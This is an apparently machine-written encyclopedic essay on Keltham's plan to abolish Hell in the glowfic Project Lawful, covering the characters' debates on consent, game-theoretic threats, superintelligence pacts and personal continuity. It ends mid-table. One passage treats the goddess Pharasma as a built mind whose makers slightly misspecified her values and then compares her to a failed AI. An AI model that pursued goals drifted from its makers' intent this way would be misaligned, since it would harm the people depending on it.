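# Keltham's plan to abolish Hell in Project Lawful

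## The story, its afterlives and what Keltham sets out to do

*Project Lawful*, which readers also call *planecrash*, is a work of online fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a pseudonymous co-author, lintamande. Yudkowsky, an American essayist on rationality, writes here as Iarwain. The hero, Keltham, dies in a plane crash and wakes in another universe, where some of the dead go to Hell and devils torture them. He resolves to end this, and to destroy that universe if the gods who run it refuse. Much of the later story is an argument about whether a world with Hell in it is worth keeping, and whether Keltham is extorting the gods or honestly refusing to accept their arrangements.

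The work is a glowfic, a story that several people write together as a series of forum posts, with each author voicing particular characters. Yudkowsky writes Keltham, and lintamande writes, among others, Carissa Sevar, the wizard who becomes Keltham's lover and later the chief opponent of his plan. Every post carries its character's name and a small portrait whose expression changes with the character's mood, and occasionally a post has a portrait and no words. The two authors began posting in 2021 and had passed a million words by 2022, many of them in lectures on logic and probability that Keltham gives to his students. Because different people write the case for destroying the world and the case against it, it is harder to read either character as a foil for the other.

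### Two worlds and nine afterlives

Keltham's home, dath ilan, is an invented society with advanced science, a single world government and no magic. Children learn the mathematics of cooperation at school, and citizens practise overthrowing the government once a year. They freeze the dying in the hope of reviving them. They have sealed off their own history, and very few know why. Keltham is a slight misfit there, more selfish than his neighbours. He wants to get rich enough to raise 144 children and prove that dath ilan had undervalued people like him.

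Golarion, the planet where he arrives, comes from Paizo's role-playing game Pathfinder. It is medieval, poor and full of magic. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Golarion*, lintamande and another writer, apprenticebard, changed it extensively from Paizo's version. The countries and most of the gods keep their names, but the gods reason by Yudkowsky's own ideas about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. This is the change that matters most for Keltham's plan. Some changes were accidental. For example, Yudkowsky misunderstood how a minor spell called Message works, and then wrote it that way consistently.

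The goddess Pharasma made Creation, which includes Golarion, the other inhabited worlds and the afterlives. Under her rules, each dead person goes to the afterlife that matches their conduct, measured on two scales, from Good to Evil and from Lawful to Chaotic.

| | Good | Neutral | Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | Heaven | Axis | Hell |
| **Neutral** | Nirvana | the Boneyard | Abaddon |
| **Chaotic** | Elysium | the Maelstrom | the Abyss |

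Hell belongs to Asmodeus, a god who prizes tyranny, slavery and pain. He also rules the country of Cheliax through his church. His devils torment the souls that reach them. After centuries, some of these souls become devils. Others, which the characters call paving stones, wear down into material for Hell and still suffer.

About one person in ten goes to Hell, according to Carissa in *the meeting of their minds*, a late thread in which she and Keltham read each other's thoughts. She thinks most of the damned got there by hurting people weaker than themselves. By her best estimate, one person in ten across history has owned slaves, and ordinary soldiers on campaign routinely rape, enslave and kill civilians.

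The cases Keltham has met are different. Pharasma's rules count selling one's soul as Evil whatever the reason, and the Chelish authorities marched his young colleagues into a banquet hall and told them to sell theirs. Chelish money is backed by souls, as other currencies have been backed by gold, and he has worked out that spending it therefore counts as trading in souls. Priests of Asmodeus can also cast Malediction, which sends its victim to Hell however they lived, and one priest was using it on children. Children who die go to the Boneyard and run wild there. Many go on to the Abyss or Abaddon. Some end up in Hell, including a few who reach the gates of Abaddon, where souls get eaten, and choose Hell instead.

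### Why the gods leave Hell alone

Certain gods, alone or in coalition, could destroy Creation, but none can gain anything by threatening to, because the gods refuse on principle to give in to threats. In the story, a threat is a conditional promise to do something one would not otherwise prefer to do, made to influence the other party. The gods will bargain with a party that truly would rather see Creation end than continue as it is, and they can check whether that preference is real. The present order is therefore a compromise under which everyone able to destroy the world prefers not to.

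This order is an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense, because no god does better by changing course alone. It can hold even if nobody likes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone values the absence of Creation at 0, and that Iomedae, a Lawful Good goddess, values the present order at 20 and a Creation without Hell at 100. If she threatened to destroy Creation unless Asmodeus gave up Hell, carrying out the threat would take her from 20 to 0. The other gods would know that she preferred not to do it, and they would ignore her.

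She could go to war instead, but Asmodeus might respond by freeing a monstrous god named Rovagug. In the legends that Keltham reads, Rovagug devoured world after world until a coalition of gods trapped him in a vault inside Golarion. Pharasma warded the vault, and Asmodeus locked it with a key that only he can turn. The same legends include a prophecy that Asmodeus will one day free Rovagug in desperation, and a war that left him with nothing worth keeping would give him a reason to do it. The gods who won the old war destroyed those who had sided with Rovagug, which partly explains why the surviving gods all want Creation to last.

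Small trades with Asmodeus remain possible, but they change who goes to Hell without abolishing it. At one point he strikes a bargain with the goddess Milani to reduce the number of souls going there. A footnote in Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* explains that Chelish temples had trained the affection out of children who were fond of other children by forcing them to commit Evil deeds, and that the temples stop doing this under the bargain.

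Mortals had no say in the gods' compromise. Such an arrangement has to satisfy those who can wreck it, and a peasant or a paving stone cannot, however much either might want Creation to end. Keltham suspects that the gods also agreed to keep mortals weak, though his evidence is circumstantial. Spells for travel between planets exist, yet nobody trades between them. Golarion has had headbands that raise intelligence, yet its people got the steam engine only after prophecy stopped working there. Irori became a god by perfecting himself, and Keltham finds it odd that so few others have done anything similar. He cannot tell whether the cause is pacts among the ancient gods or Pharasma's own decree.

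On the same invented scale, Keltham would come to rate the present order well below zero, but he arrives with neither that preference nor the power to act on it. Someone with both would upset the compromise, because the gods could no longer count on everyone with that power to prefer Creation as it stands.

### From the crash to the resolve

Keltham lands beside Carissa at the Worldwound, a frontier where the Chelish army holds back an endless flow of demons. She reads his mind and reports him to her superiors, who see at once how valuable his knowledge could be. They house him in a villa and assign him a class of young wizards, and the enterprise is named Project Lawful. Keltham believes he has found honest trading partners. He teaches the wizards mathematics and works out how to use a household cleaning spell in industrial chemistry.

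Cheliax meanwhile hides nearly everything about itself from him. The servants at the villa are slaves, and so are the fire elementals who heat the water. His hosts also conceal the public executions, the gladiatorial games, what happens in Hell and what people in Golarion mean by "Evil". Before he finds out, they hope to learn as much science from him as they can and tempt him towards their own morals. Keltham half suspects a conspiracy for a long time but never tests the idea thoroughly. According to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, he learns the truth only at the end of the sixth thread, "what the truth can destroy".

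Keltham escapes to Osirion, a country outside Asmodeus's control, and spends his first days there reading about gods, other planets and Rovagug. He is also waiting to hear whether he must wipe out a large part of Cheliax. He has realised that a wizard could use Wish, one of the most powerful spells in Golarion, to create antimatter and level a country with it. The Osirians expect to use this without bloodshed, by sending the Chelish queen a peace treaty and giving her five minutes to sign it. As with threats between gods, they can send the envoy only if their ruler, the Pharaoh, really prefers destroying Cheliax to his other options and Keltham really would help to do it, because the queen will know whether they mean it.

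Keltham then sees Hell in a magical vision. He asks for no further detail and never looks again. He thinks he might be living in something like a story, where people become more real when a main character pays attention to them, and he does not want to make a soul in torment more real.

Because of the vision and what he has learned about the damned, Keltham decides he would rather destroy Creation than let the Evil afterlives go on as they are. Readers from dath ilan would recognise the type, since according to TV Tropes a stock villain of their fiction is a man who decides that suffering outweighs everything else in the universe and sets out to end everything.

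In *the meeting of their minds*, four months after his arrival, Keltham remembers the decision as the point where the consequences he cared about conflicted with the rules he lived by, and he broke into pieces. He stayed sane by deciding to, which dath ilan teaches as an emergency measure, and came to think of himself as "something of a mausoleum" to the earlier Keltham's last wishes. He did not want to kill trillions of people, and he took care not to dull his horror at the prospect, because that would make him readier to destroy the world and because Pharasma might read the change as preparation for extortion.

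### The plan

Carissa leaves Osirion to join Keltham at his hideout, the Doom Base, still hoping to find another way. By the time they open their minds to each other, both have used Wishes and enchanted headbands to raise their intelligence to 29 on the game's scale. An ordinary person in Golarion scores about 10, and Keltham puts the dath ilani average at 17. Carissa first looks for an easy way to free the damned without risking anyone else, but finds none. The plan Keltham shows her has three stages.

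Keltham must first become a god, because he doubts that a mortal could rig Creation for destruction. The quickest way is to touch the Starstone, which turns mortals into gods, as it did Iomedae. It sits inside a fortress full of lethal defences, and Achaekek, a godlike being who kills any mortal who deliberately tries to become a god, waits beyond them. Keltham intends to kill him. According to TV Tropes, antimatter cannot hurt such a creature, but a large enough blast can move him, and touching the Starstone can kill a god. Keltham also worries that the stone might determine his purposes as a god, so he has reworked his conflicting desires into something close to a utility function, a single consistent ranking of outcomes, which he hopes will survive the change.

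Then he needs the means to end Creation. His main targets are Pharasma's Seal and her Spire, structures in the Boneyard that he thinks hold the rest of Creation together, and he would destroy as many of the material worlds as he could at the same time. He would also free Rovagug, partly because Asmodeus might leave Hell to fight, and the damned would then notice something before the end. That matters to Keltham because of what he believes happens to minds when their world stops. He would trigger the destruction from Golarion, the one place he knows of where prophecy has failed and the gods cannot see what is coming.

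Destroying Hell alone would be harder. Asmodeus has arranged that, in practice, nobody can destroy his seat on Hell's ninth layer without destroying Creation too. Even if someone could, Pharasma might build a second Hell and find it another master. Keltham plans to use Wishes to carry the people he knows, including Carissa's family, to an ark in Elysium, but Carissa doubts that any part of Elysium they could reach would outlast the rest.

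The plan depends on the gods not noticing it in time. They read mortal minds badly, and Keltham hides his own by magic as often as he can. His low rank also helps, because everyone assumes that a wizard of the lowest rank cannot end the world. But the secret is poorly kept. Osirion runs a prediction market on whether he is trying to release Rovagug, and the gods can see the odds.

Last, he will face Pharasma and offer her a choice between changing Creation and losing it. He wants the torment ended, safeguards so that it cannot start again, and freedom for mortals to rise as far as they can. He refuses to count on her agreeing. He tells Carissa that, morally, he is destroying Creation, and that he deserves no credit if Pharasma or some other god makes something else happen. He does become a god and build the weapons, and the other gods agree to close Hell.

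## Keltham's case: a world with Hell is a trade its victims never accepted

Keltham's main objection to Creation is that its victims never consented to it. In *the meeting of their minds* he treats Pharasma's world as a trade between her and everyone who lives in it. Some people get a decent life and a pleasant afterlife, and others get Hell. He thinks an arrangement that leaves nine people better off and ruins the tenth is not a voluntary trade. He believes that Pharasma imposes it because she does not expect beings so much smaller than she is to threaten her, and that she would have no right to object if he destroyed her over it.

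Taken strictly, this rule would let one miserable soul veto a universe, and Keltham is not sure he wants to go that far. But he would call off a trade that ruined one person in a hundred, and Carissa estimates that about one in ten goes to Hell. Her estimate doesn't include people who go to the Abyss or Abaddon, so the share who end up somewhere terrible is presumably higher.

For smaller proportions, Keltham offers only a dath ilani parable about a city with a million happy people, a thousand forsaken, miserable children, and a vote with an overwhelming majority. Its moral is that such a majority does not make a thing right. The children are about one in a thousand of the city, a tenth of the proportion Keltham commits himself to, so his people may teach a stricter rule than his own. But the moral doesn't settle what anyone should do about the city, and it isn't obvious that they should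 burn it down with everyone inside.

When someone turns down an ordinary trade, both sides go back to where they were before, but people in Creation have nowhere to go back to. If Keltham refuses on behalf of the tenth person, he ends the world for the other nine, who did not agree to that either. Carissa accuses him of smashing everyone else's trades with Pharasma, which they ought to be free to accept or reject for themselves. His answer depends on his belief that people whose world ends mostly go on living somewhere else. Without that belief, the nine would have as good a claim to a veto as the tenth, and he could not choose between them on the basis of consent alone.

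People cannot easily withdraw from the trade on their own. Pharasma counts suicide as murder, so a slave who tries to leave that way risks an Evil afterlife.

### Would anyone say yes?

Keltham tells Carissa that he could change his mind if a paving stone wanted to go on existing even in Hell. They could test this by using a Wish to pull one out of Hell and reading its thoughts, if it still has any. He would want to know how much reflection the soul needed to reach that view, and how loudly it was begging someone to ignore the reflection and kill it.

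Carissa does not claim that a paving stone would want to stay, and she has met people in Golarion who would rather not exist. She suggests that the arrangement might still be acceptable if everyone saw the range of possible lives before birth and agreed to take their chances, or if all of Hell's former victims will think, ten thousand years after somebody repairs it, that existence was worth the suffering. She also raises the possibility that paving stones feel nothing, and that Asmodeus hides this because the sight of them is useful to him. She has no evidence for any of these ideas and considers the last one unlikely.

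Asking the living would be easier, but Keltham distrusts what they would tell him. He suspects that Golarion's people have evolved not to think clearly about Hell. Parents who really believed their children might go there would have fewer children, so over many generations the people left would be those who could ignore the prospect, though they would suffer just as much in Hell.

Carissa answers that most people who ever lived were farmers who knew only vague legends, and that few could control how many children they had except by lifelong celibacy. Clear thinking also helped them plan crops and judge when to flee an enemy, so evolution should have favoured it. Her objection is strong, and Keltham admits he cannot tell whether Golarion bred clear thinking out or dath ilan bred it in.

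Keltham's concern for consent extends beyond pain. He once met a lantern archon, a cheerful glowing creature from Heaven, and he worries about how Heaven makes them. If ordinary people arrive there and become happy but stupid, with no memory of their lives, and nobody explained this beforehand, he might decide that Heaven must be abolished too. His aim would be to stop Heaven from making more lantern archons, though he doesn't object to a creature enjoying being one. Carissa agrees that transforming someone this way would be horrifying, close to murder, but she doesn't see how more murder would improve it. She is also confident that most people reach Heaven as themselves and that any later change is probably voluntary.

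### Who the damned are

A defender of Pharasma could say that the damned gave up their say in the matter through their actions. Carissa comes close to this position. She thinks Pharasma's rules overlap with human values by about 90%, and that most people in Golarion find it right that bad people go to Hell, though she does not especially agree with them.

Keltham answers by pointing to his students in Cheliax, who were about his own age and had far less education. The authorities ordered them to sell their souls, and they had grown up believing that anyone who refused would die, go straight to Hell and suffer more there. Cheliax had already forced them to cast Acid Splash, an attack spell, on their classmates and later on prisoners and orphans. Mind-readers checked them for disloyalty, so even thinking about their situation was dangerous. One of them, Peranza, sold her soul and went to Hell.

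Another, Ione Sala, escaped that fate only because the god Nethys made her an oracle. After leaving Cheliax, she atoned and moved from Evil to Neutral, then almost at once became Neutral Good because of her own character. Keltham takes this as a sign that she had been rated Evil more because of where she lived than because of who she was.

People need not do anything to be damned by Malediction, and they need only shop with the soul-backed currency to be damned by it. Keltham does not know how many people the currency damns, but he infers that it must matter from the trouble Cheliax takes over it.

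Keltham knows his sample is biased. Whoever arranged his arrival may have put him where he would meet exactly these people. He can name a handful of Chelish officials who might deserve freezing for everyone's protection, but he barely saw even them do anything wrong. Carissa adds that his students were too young to have done what older Chelish wizards do. They had not yet read minds to catch deserters at the Worldwound or had subordinates to punish. She thinks Cheliax mostly makes people evil in the ordinary human way.

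His cases are therefore weak evidence of what fraction of the damned are innocent, but better evidence of the rules. Peranza's case alone shows that Pharasma will let a forced sale send someone to Hell, and Cheliax shows what a government can do with such a rule. Keltham fears that the rest of Creation could become like Cheliax, because he does not think Asmodeus is less likely to remake it than Iomedae, a much younger god, is to save it.

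Even if everyone in Hell had earned some punishment, Keltham would object to the amount. Hell torments people until they forget their own names and the harm they did, and then goes on tormenting them. He finds no desire in himself to punish anyone like that. He also doubts that evolution would have produced one, since he sees no reason why early humans would have benefited from answering limited wrongs with unlimited punishment. He guesses that people would never invent Hell unless they grew up in a world that had one. People on Earth invented it anyway, so his guess seems wrong, as he warns it may be. But his objection to endless punishment does not depend on that guess. Carissa grants that nobody deserves torture for the rest of the universe's lifetime, at least if someone can provide them with anything better.

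Keltham's view of guilt grew more extreme as he became more intelligent. He had tried to respect the people of Golarion as adults with their own strengths and plans. Once his intelligence reached 27, he could see the Evil ones only as larger versions of the wild children in the Boneyard. He thought they understood neither the pain they caused nor the pain they were bringing on themselves, so he took their damning themselves as the final proof of their innocence.

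Carissa is not sure that being muddled stops a person from being evil or deserving punishment. Her doubt seems fair, because by Keltham's standard hardly anyone in Golarion could be guilty of anything, and Peranza's story would add nothing to the argument. Keltham tells her that his position doesn't depend on any of this, since he would refuse the trade whatever the damned had done.

Keltham and Carissa agree that nobody should be free to choose Hell. In dath ilan, Keltham wanted people to have more room to make their own mistakes, since people learn from mistakes. But people do not recover from Hell, so he thinks a competent government should keep them out until they can show that they understand the choice. Carissa accepts this because people who get to Hell generally stop wanting to be there.

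### Rules that Asmodeus can exploit

Carissa points out that Pharasma's idea of Evil could match the human idea in 99 cases out of 100 and still produce a terrible world, because Asmodeus could search for the remaining case and build a society around it. Keltham thinks soul-trading is such a case. If nobody were trying to exploit the rule, perhaps only wicked people would trade souls, and the trade would be a good sign of wickedness. But Asmodeus wants people to count as Evil, so he looks for ways to make ordinary people trade their souls, and offering money works very well. The general principle, which economists on Earth call Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to manipulate it.

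Keltham argues that a being as intelligent as Pharasma should have foreseen this, so if she did nothing about it, she did not care whether the people she damned were wicked in any ordinary sense. He reasons similarly that, at best, she mildly disliked the idea of priests using Malediction to send children to Hell and allowed it in exchange for something she wanted more. The inference is weaker if she had no choice, because she may dislike what she cannot change. Carissa doubts that Pharasma can change very much about how Creation works.

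In one legend, Pharasma is the last survivor of an earlier universe. Keltham suspects that people in that universe built her and tried to give her their own values but got it slightly wrong, and that she then consumed their universe because she preferred a different one. Her makers may have had written laws against trading souls and imprisoned people who broke them. She would have learned to punish people who break written rules by sending them somewhere they dislike, without learning what the rules or the prisons were for.

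He wishes they had failed more completely. A wholly alien Pharasma might have filled Creation with odd shapes, but this one is human enough to care about hurting people. He concludes that nobody should try to give a godlike being humanlike values without being certain of getting them exactly right. If he had to build a god to fix Golarion, he would give it one narrow task and leave his own values out.

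Keltham thinks a failed AI would turn out differently from Pharasma. Golarion's wizards can cast a spell that makes a mind cleverer without understanding how it works, and he imagines that Pharasma's makers used similar magic, so that a small mistake left her values recognisably close to theirs. A small mistake in a computer program can have much stranger results, such as a mind that might be just as satisfied with tiny dolls shaped like people, which take fewer resources to make. Carissa suspects that minds like Pharasma, whose values are close to what their makers wanted but not quite right, are common even without magic. Keltham replies that anyone skilled enough to get that close on the first attempt probably has methods good enough to get the values right.

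He is open to revising his low opinion of Pharasma. He suspects something from outside Creation lies sealed under a forest in Cheliax, and he has considered releasing it and trying to talk to it by tapping out prime numbers. If it horrified him as much as such things horrify everyone else, he might conclude that Pharasma is fairly nice for a being of her size.

### Beings with more to lose than to gain

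Keltham also has a theory about why he is in Golarion. He assumes that reality contains many universes beyond Creation, and that some have produced superintelligences, minds far more powerful than any god he has met. He sorts these minds by what they care about. His scores below measure how much better or worse an ordinary piece of reality would become, by a given mind's standards, if it were rearranged in the best or worst possible way.

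| What the mind cares about | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement | If everyone tormented everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally-Caring: only its own experiences or surroundings | no figure given | no figure given | It would defend its own territory |
| Positively-Caring: what happens anywhere, with more to gain | +100 | −1 | It would be slightly sad |
| Negatively-Caring: what happens anywhere, with more to lose | +1 | −100 | It would go to extreme lengths to prevent this |

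Keltham thinks most humans are Negatively-Caring, because the worst thing that can happen to a person is worse than the best thing is good. He regards Carissa as a rare exception, and he worries that Sarenrae, a goddess of healing and redemption, is another. She might prefer ten people in Hell and one redeemed in Nirvana to none of the eleven ever existing.

The numbers fit his limit of one in a hundred, though he does not connect the two himself. If they applied to people, with a good life as the best arrangement and Hell as the worst, someone Negatively-Caring would value a hundred people with one in Hell at 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. With ten in Hell, the total would be 90 − 1,000 = −910. Someone Positively-Caring would value the group with ten in Hell at 9,000 − 10 = 8,990 and see little reason to object.

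Negatively-Caring minds have a strong reason to make a pact that none of them will let anyone deliberately bring about what another member hates most. Keltham thinks that powerful enough minds could work out each other's reasoning even if they live in separate universes and can't exchange messages. Each could then keep the pact because it predicts that the other will cooperate only if it does.

Mortals cannot make predictions like that, so they cannot join. They still benefit, because civilisations like dath ilan may one day produce minds that can make them, and those minds will hate the torture of mortals. Keltham illustrates this with a being that cares only about the shapes of matter. It likes rounded rectangular spirals, loathes hyperbolic ones and may feel nothing. It would still stop someone from torturing a mortal, because dath ilan's descendants would in return stop someone from spitefully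 making hyperbolic spirals.

Such a bargain would be inefficient. Keltham supposes that the spiral-lover gives dath ilan's descendants only a 10% chance of existing, and expects those descendants to underestimate tenfold how much of reality contains a spiral-lover who could reciprocate. Each unit of effort it spends then brings about a hundredth of a unit in return, so it must give up 100 good spirals to prevent one bad one. If a good spiral is worth +1 point and a bad one −100, the spiral-lover breaks even. If a good spiral is worth +100 and a bad one −1, it would give up 10,000 points to avoid losing one. Keltham therefore expects mainly Negatively-Caring minds to join the pact.

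Carissa finds this the bleakest possible picture of reality, full of beings who would count the end of the universe among the best outcomes. Keltham says she has misunderstood them, because a being that minds one person's torture more than it values ten happy lives has no reason to destroy a world where nobody is being tortured. Dath ilan's people weigh torture this way, and they fought to preserve their civilisation. He says this is also why he is giving Pharasma the chance to change Creation before he destroys it.

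Keltham thinks that Pharasma, and the unknown Makers of the larger magical world around Creation, must be Locally-Caring, because Golarion would look very different if they bargained with distant minds. He therefore guesses that a Negatively-Caring mind near the Makers sent him, by trading with them to let something be done about Hell. The Makers dislike interference, and they would have demanded far more in exchange for letting in a superintelligence than for letting one young man be dropped beside Carissa at the Worldwound.

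This does not explain why Keltham landed among several plausible lovers, which looks more like the plot of a story than a rescue mission. He suggests that a second being contributed to the journey because it wants travel between worlds to resemble romance novels. He and Carissa agree that this is not a good theory, and he keeps it mainly so that he can notice when something contradicts it. She thinks meddling by Nethys and another god, Cayden Cailean, explains most of what he finds strange.

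She also doubts that many minds care about other universes, since evolved creatures tend to put themselves, their families and their nations first. Keltham replies that it is simpler to care about a pattern wherever it occurs than in only one place, and that minds which do so could bargain among themselves even if they were a minority. Neither of them can test this, but the consent argument does not depend on whether anyone sent him.

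The theory does affect how long he is willing to wait. Carissa would spend decades looking for other ways to conquer Hell. Keltham reasons that if distant minds want Hell gone and it still exists, intervening must take a lot of resources, and if he fails they may never send anyone else. He would wait decades only if he expected to learn enough to justify the delay and did not expect the gods to catch him first.

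## Carissa's case: ceasing to exist is worse than Hell

Carissa also wants Hell to end, but she thinks destroying Creation would be worse than leaving Hell as it is. She grew up in Cheliax, worshipped Asmodeus and hoped to become a devil. During Project Lawful she led the effort to deceive Keltham, and she says she got the job because nobody else wanted so badly to understand him. By the time of *the meeting of their minds*, she has turned against Asmodeus and is trying to kill him. She has also discarded the values she thinks she held only to survive in Cheliax.

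Carissa still loves being alive. When she was four, a teacher beat her for misunderstanding an instruction, and she took comfort in her future selves, who wanted her to live because they could exist only through her. She thinks being born in Golarion is a favour and ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell. She would accept infinite suffering in exchange for even a brief human life. She has said aloud, in case any higher power is listening, that it may copy her, even to enslave or torture the copies.

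Some of her other values would alarm most readers. She thinks it is fine to hurt people if it makes them stronger, but wrong to weaken them. She would allow slavery if the owner had created the slaves or had saved them when nobody else would. She also thinks it is wrong not to create new people when one can.

Ordinary death bothers Carissa much less than annihilation, because in Creation the dead go on to an afterlife. Keltham asks what she would want if the gods offered to end Hell on condition that he destroy all life on Golarion. She says that would be worth it. But his own plan would also destroy the afterlives, and with them trillions of people who are mostly content or at least want to go on living. She points out that even slaves and prisoners rarely want to die.

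This objection holds even if the damned would be better off not existing, because Keltham would also be killing the living and everyone in Heaven, Elysium, Nirvana and Axis without asking them. He doubts that people in Golarion reason well enough to be asked. Carissa replies that they are not his slaves, and that someone who has heard all the facts and still chooses Heaven should get Heaven. Keltham tentatively agrees to leave that choice to the individual, but if he destroyed Creation, nobody would be left to make it.

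### A narrower plan

Carissa feels no urgency about ending Hell. She would be satisfied with building a civilisation that could work out a safer way to end it. People could end some horrors without the gods' help. For example, contraception would mean fewer unwanted babies, and manufactured diamonds would let people resurrect the babies who died, so hardly any would be left to run wild in the Boneyard. She also has a selfish reason to want Hell gone. She wants Golarion to last forever, and she believes that people like Keltham will keep turning up to destroy its universe as long as Hell exists there.

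Her patience is easier to defend if one shares her view that existing in Hell is better than not existing. Each decade spent on research leaves the souls made into paving stones in torment for ten more years, and Keltham suspects she has never understood what pain is like for people who don't become successful devils.

Her best argument does not depend on this disagreement. She points out that Keltham has options besides destroying Creation and doing nothing about Hell, so he should compare his plan's chance of ending Hell with that of the next best plan, which might spare everyone else. Even if he prefers no Creation to the present one, a plan less likely to end Hell could still be better by his own values.

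As an invented example, suppose Keltham values the absence of Creation at 0, Creation with Hell at −100 and Creation without Hell at 50. This leaves out the chance that Pharasma gives in, which Keltham also tries to disregard. If his plan has a 90% chance of destroying Creation and otherwise changes nothing, its expected value is −10. A narrower plan that ends Hell with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing is worth 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which also comes to −10 when *p* is 60%. If he values a Creation without Hell at only 5, the narrower plan needs about an 86% chance of success to match his own. The more he values a Creation without Hell, the more risk of failure he should accept to save it, so Carissa concentrates on convincing him that destruction would be a far greater loss than he realises.

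Keltham replies that destroying Creation looks much easier than destroying Hell alone, because of how Asmodeus has protected his seat on the ninth layer. Carissa is puzzled that a future Keltham could send a signal through the whole universe and then painlessly destroy it, but could not do the same to Hell. She suggests he might arrange for gods elsewhere to counteract the weapon in their own domains. He answers that the signal was only hypothetical, and that disturbing the first eight layers of Hell is probably easier than destroying the ninth.

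He also worries that afterwards all of Creation could become like Cheliax, and that Pharasma might put Zon-Kuthon, a cruel god now locked in a vault, in charge of a second Hell. Dath ilan taught him to look for arrangements that people can know will stay safe, and he sees nothing in Creation to stop it from getting worse.

Carissa thinks a second Hell is very unlikely. It would be a bigger change than any Pharasma is known to have made, and no god except Zon-Kuthon would benefit. She wants safeguards too, but would try to get them from the other gods before making them a condition of Creation's survival. She also asks Keltham how unlikely a new Hell would have to be for him to accept the risk, since the laws of dath ilan's universe don't rule one out either. The question is fair, because if the possibility alone were enough to condemn a universe, he would have to condemn his own. He doesn't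 give her a number.

### How real is a person?

Keltham's plan would be much harder to justify if he thought everyone in Creation would stop existing. He believes most of them would go on living in other universes, because of the physics he learned in dath ilan. The characters use the word "realityfluid" for how real a person or world is relative to everything else that exists.

He begins by comparing realness to motion. Nobody inside the universe can measure how fast the whole of it is moving, and physics doesn't need that speed because it deals only with relative motion. In quantum mechanics, as dath ilan understands it, an experiment can split the world into two branches, one twice as real as the other. Someone who runs the experiment finds themselves in the more real branch two-thirds of the time. A version of them who gets the less real branch a thousand times in a row exists, but is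 only 1/3^1000 as real as the person who started.

If every branch became twice as real, these proportions would stay the same and nobody would notice. Keltham concludes that realness has meaning only by comparison. If versions of Carissa made up 12 of reality's 36 units, she would be a third of everything, and she would still be a third if both numbers doubled.

Keltham then argues that nobody creates a person from nothing. There are finitely many ways to arrange the atoms in Carissa's body, so a large enough reality already contains every possible version of her. When Asmodeus makes a slave, he only increases how much of that person's existence is spent in slavery, and Keltham doesn't see why the slave should be grateful.

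The same reasoning applies to destroying a world. Its people become rarer, so others are less likely to meet them, but they don't feel any less real to themselves. The only difference they could experience is which futures they have. Keltham thinks they are better off if those futures are better on average.

Carissa calls this view "average utilitarianism". On Earth, the term usually means judging an outcome by people's average welfare instead of the total. One of the versions Keltham describes, Average Fate utility, is based on the average quality, for each moment of a person's experience, of all the later moments that include a memory of it. Moments count for more if they are more real.

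Carissa isn't persuaded. She had expected dath ilan to have a good explanation for its values, so hearing one doesn't change hers. She wants to exist in as many universes as possible, for as long as possible, with her parents and sister alive there too. She would be distressed to learn that someone murdered her half the times she fell asleep, even though the versions who woke up would never notice.

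She also sees a great difference between making people happy everywhere and killing them wherever they are unusually sad. Suppose that a person exists equally in two worlds, with a life worth 10 in one and −6 in the other, for an average of 2. Improving the second life to 10 would raise the average to 10, but so would killing the person in the second world, so the two acts are equally good if only the average matters.

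Keltham admits that her preferences are coherent, though he finds it strange that she treats being more common as a benefit to herself. He doubts that most people would agree with her unless someone encouraged them to. Carissa seems right that physics cannot settle this. Even if realness is only relative, people can care how much of reality they occupy. But her answer doesn't show that the damned care about it, and they are the ones who would have to stay in Hell for it.

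Keltham has one piece of evidence that he can't share. He remembers his plane crashing and then waking up in Golarion. He takes this as direct confirmation that people continue after death, but Carissa thinks it shows only that something copied a dying man. She grants that she should care about exact copies of herself, but if someone wiped her out of a billion universes and made a copy in another, she would think almost everything that mattered had been lost.

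### The Hells he would leave behind

Carissa also argues that Keltham's plan would fail by his own theory. He woke up in Golarion because he died in nearly every version of dath ilan where his plane crashed. If something had instantly destroyed 99% of those worlds instead, he would have found himself in the remaining 1%, still on his way to his destination.

She thinks the same would happen to the damned. There are other versions of Creation where Keltham never arrived, a god crushed him first, or he happened to have a heart attack. If he destroys this Hell, the people in it will find themselves in those other Hells, with no break in their suffering. For them to experience being rescued, he would have to fix Hell instead of destroying it.

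Keltham's answer is to make sure they notice something first, such as an explosion or a trumpet call heard in every afterlife. Someone who remembers the trumpet can't continue as a person in a Hell where it never sounded. Rescuers in other universes could then copy that person, with all their memories, from just after the signal.

Carissa replies that in some worlds the trumpet will sound but the destruction will fail, and that most people who heard it will end up there. To put her point as a formula, let *f* be how real a soul remains in the worlds where Keltham's plan fails after the signal, and *r* how real the rescuers make their copies of it. The soul's chance of finding itself still in Creation is *f*/(*f* + *r*). If *f* is one in a thousand and *r* is one in a million, that chance is about 99.9%. The signal helps only if failures after it are rarer than rescues.

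Keltham's own experience makes him think some worlds could be extremely rare. In a few versions of dath ilan, his plane crash must have been a hallucination or an elaborate drill. He woke up in Golarion instead, so he infers that those worlds were far rarer than Golarion, which could itself have only a tiny amount of realness.

Keltham's plan may not be as reliable as a plane crash. He has no definite way of sounding a trumpet in Hell, and mainly hopes that the damned will notice when he frees Rovagug. But the gods have defeated Rovagug before, so there could be many worlds where the damned notice the fighting and Creation survives, which are the worlds Carissa is worried about.

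She also asks why rescuers would wait until someone's world ended. If she were being tortured in Hell, she would want them to copy her from when she was at her best, and she would be angry if they chose a traumatised wreck instead. Keltham says there probably are faint copies of her from every moment of her life, each with a tiny fraction of her present realness. He says she would experience moving to one only if most of her realness here had ended.

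Keltham expects the rescuers to be kind, because beings that don't care about people would mostly have no reason to make any. He takes his arrival as some evidence for this, though he admits that whoever sent him might be deceiving him. Carissa expects at least some of the other universes to be nasty, so she thinks destroying Creation would send some of its people somewhere like Hell.

Carissa thinks that if Hell were gone, Keltham's theory of continuation would give him no reason to destroy the rest of Creation. He objects to a Creation where the gods keep mortals from rising, even if nobody is in agony. But if his theory is right, those mortals will eventually spend an eternity in better places, and they lose little by living in Golarion and Heaven first, while if it is wrong, destroying Creation kills them for good. The argument is weaker for Hell, because Hell damages people so badly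 that later rescuers might not be able to restore them.

### What they could test

Keltham suggests listing every disagreement that an experiment could settle, and starting with the easy tests that would teach them the most. They propose several tests but leave them for later.

| Proposed test | What Carissa expects or hopes | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Free a paving stone and read its thoughts | She makes no firm prediction | Keltham could change his mind if it would rather stay in Hell than become rarer |
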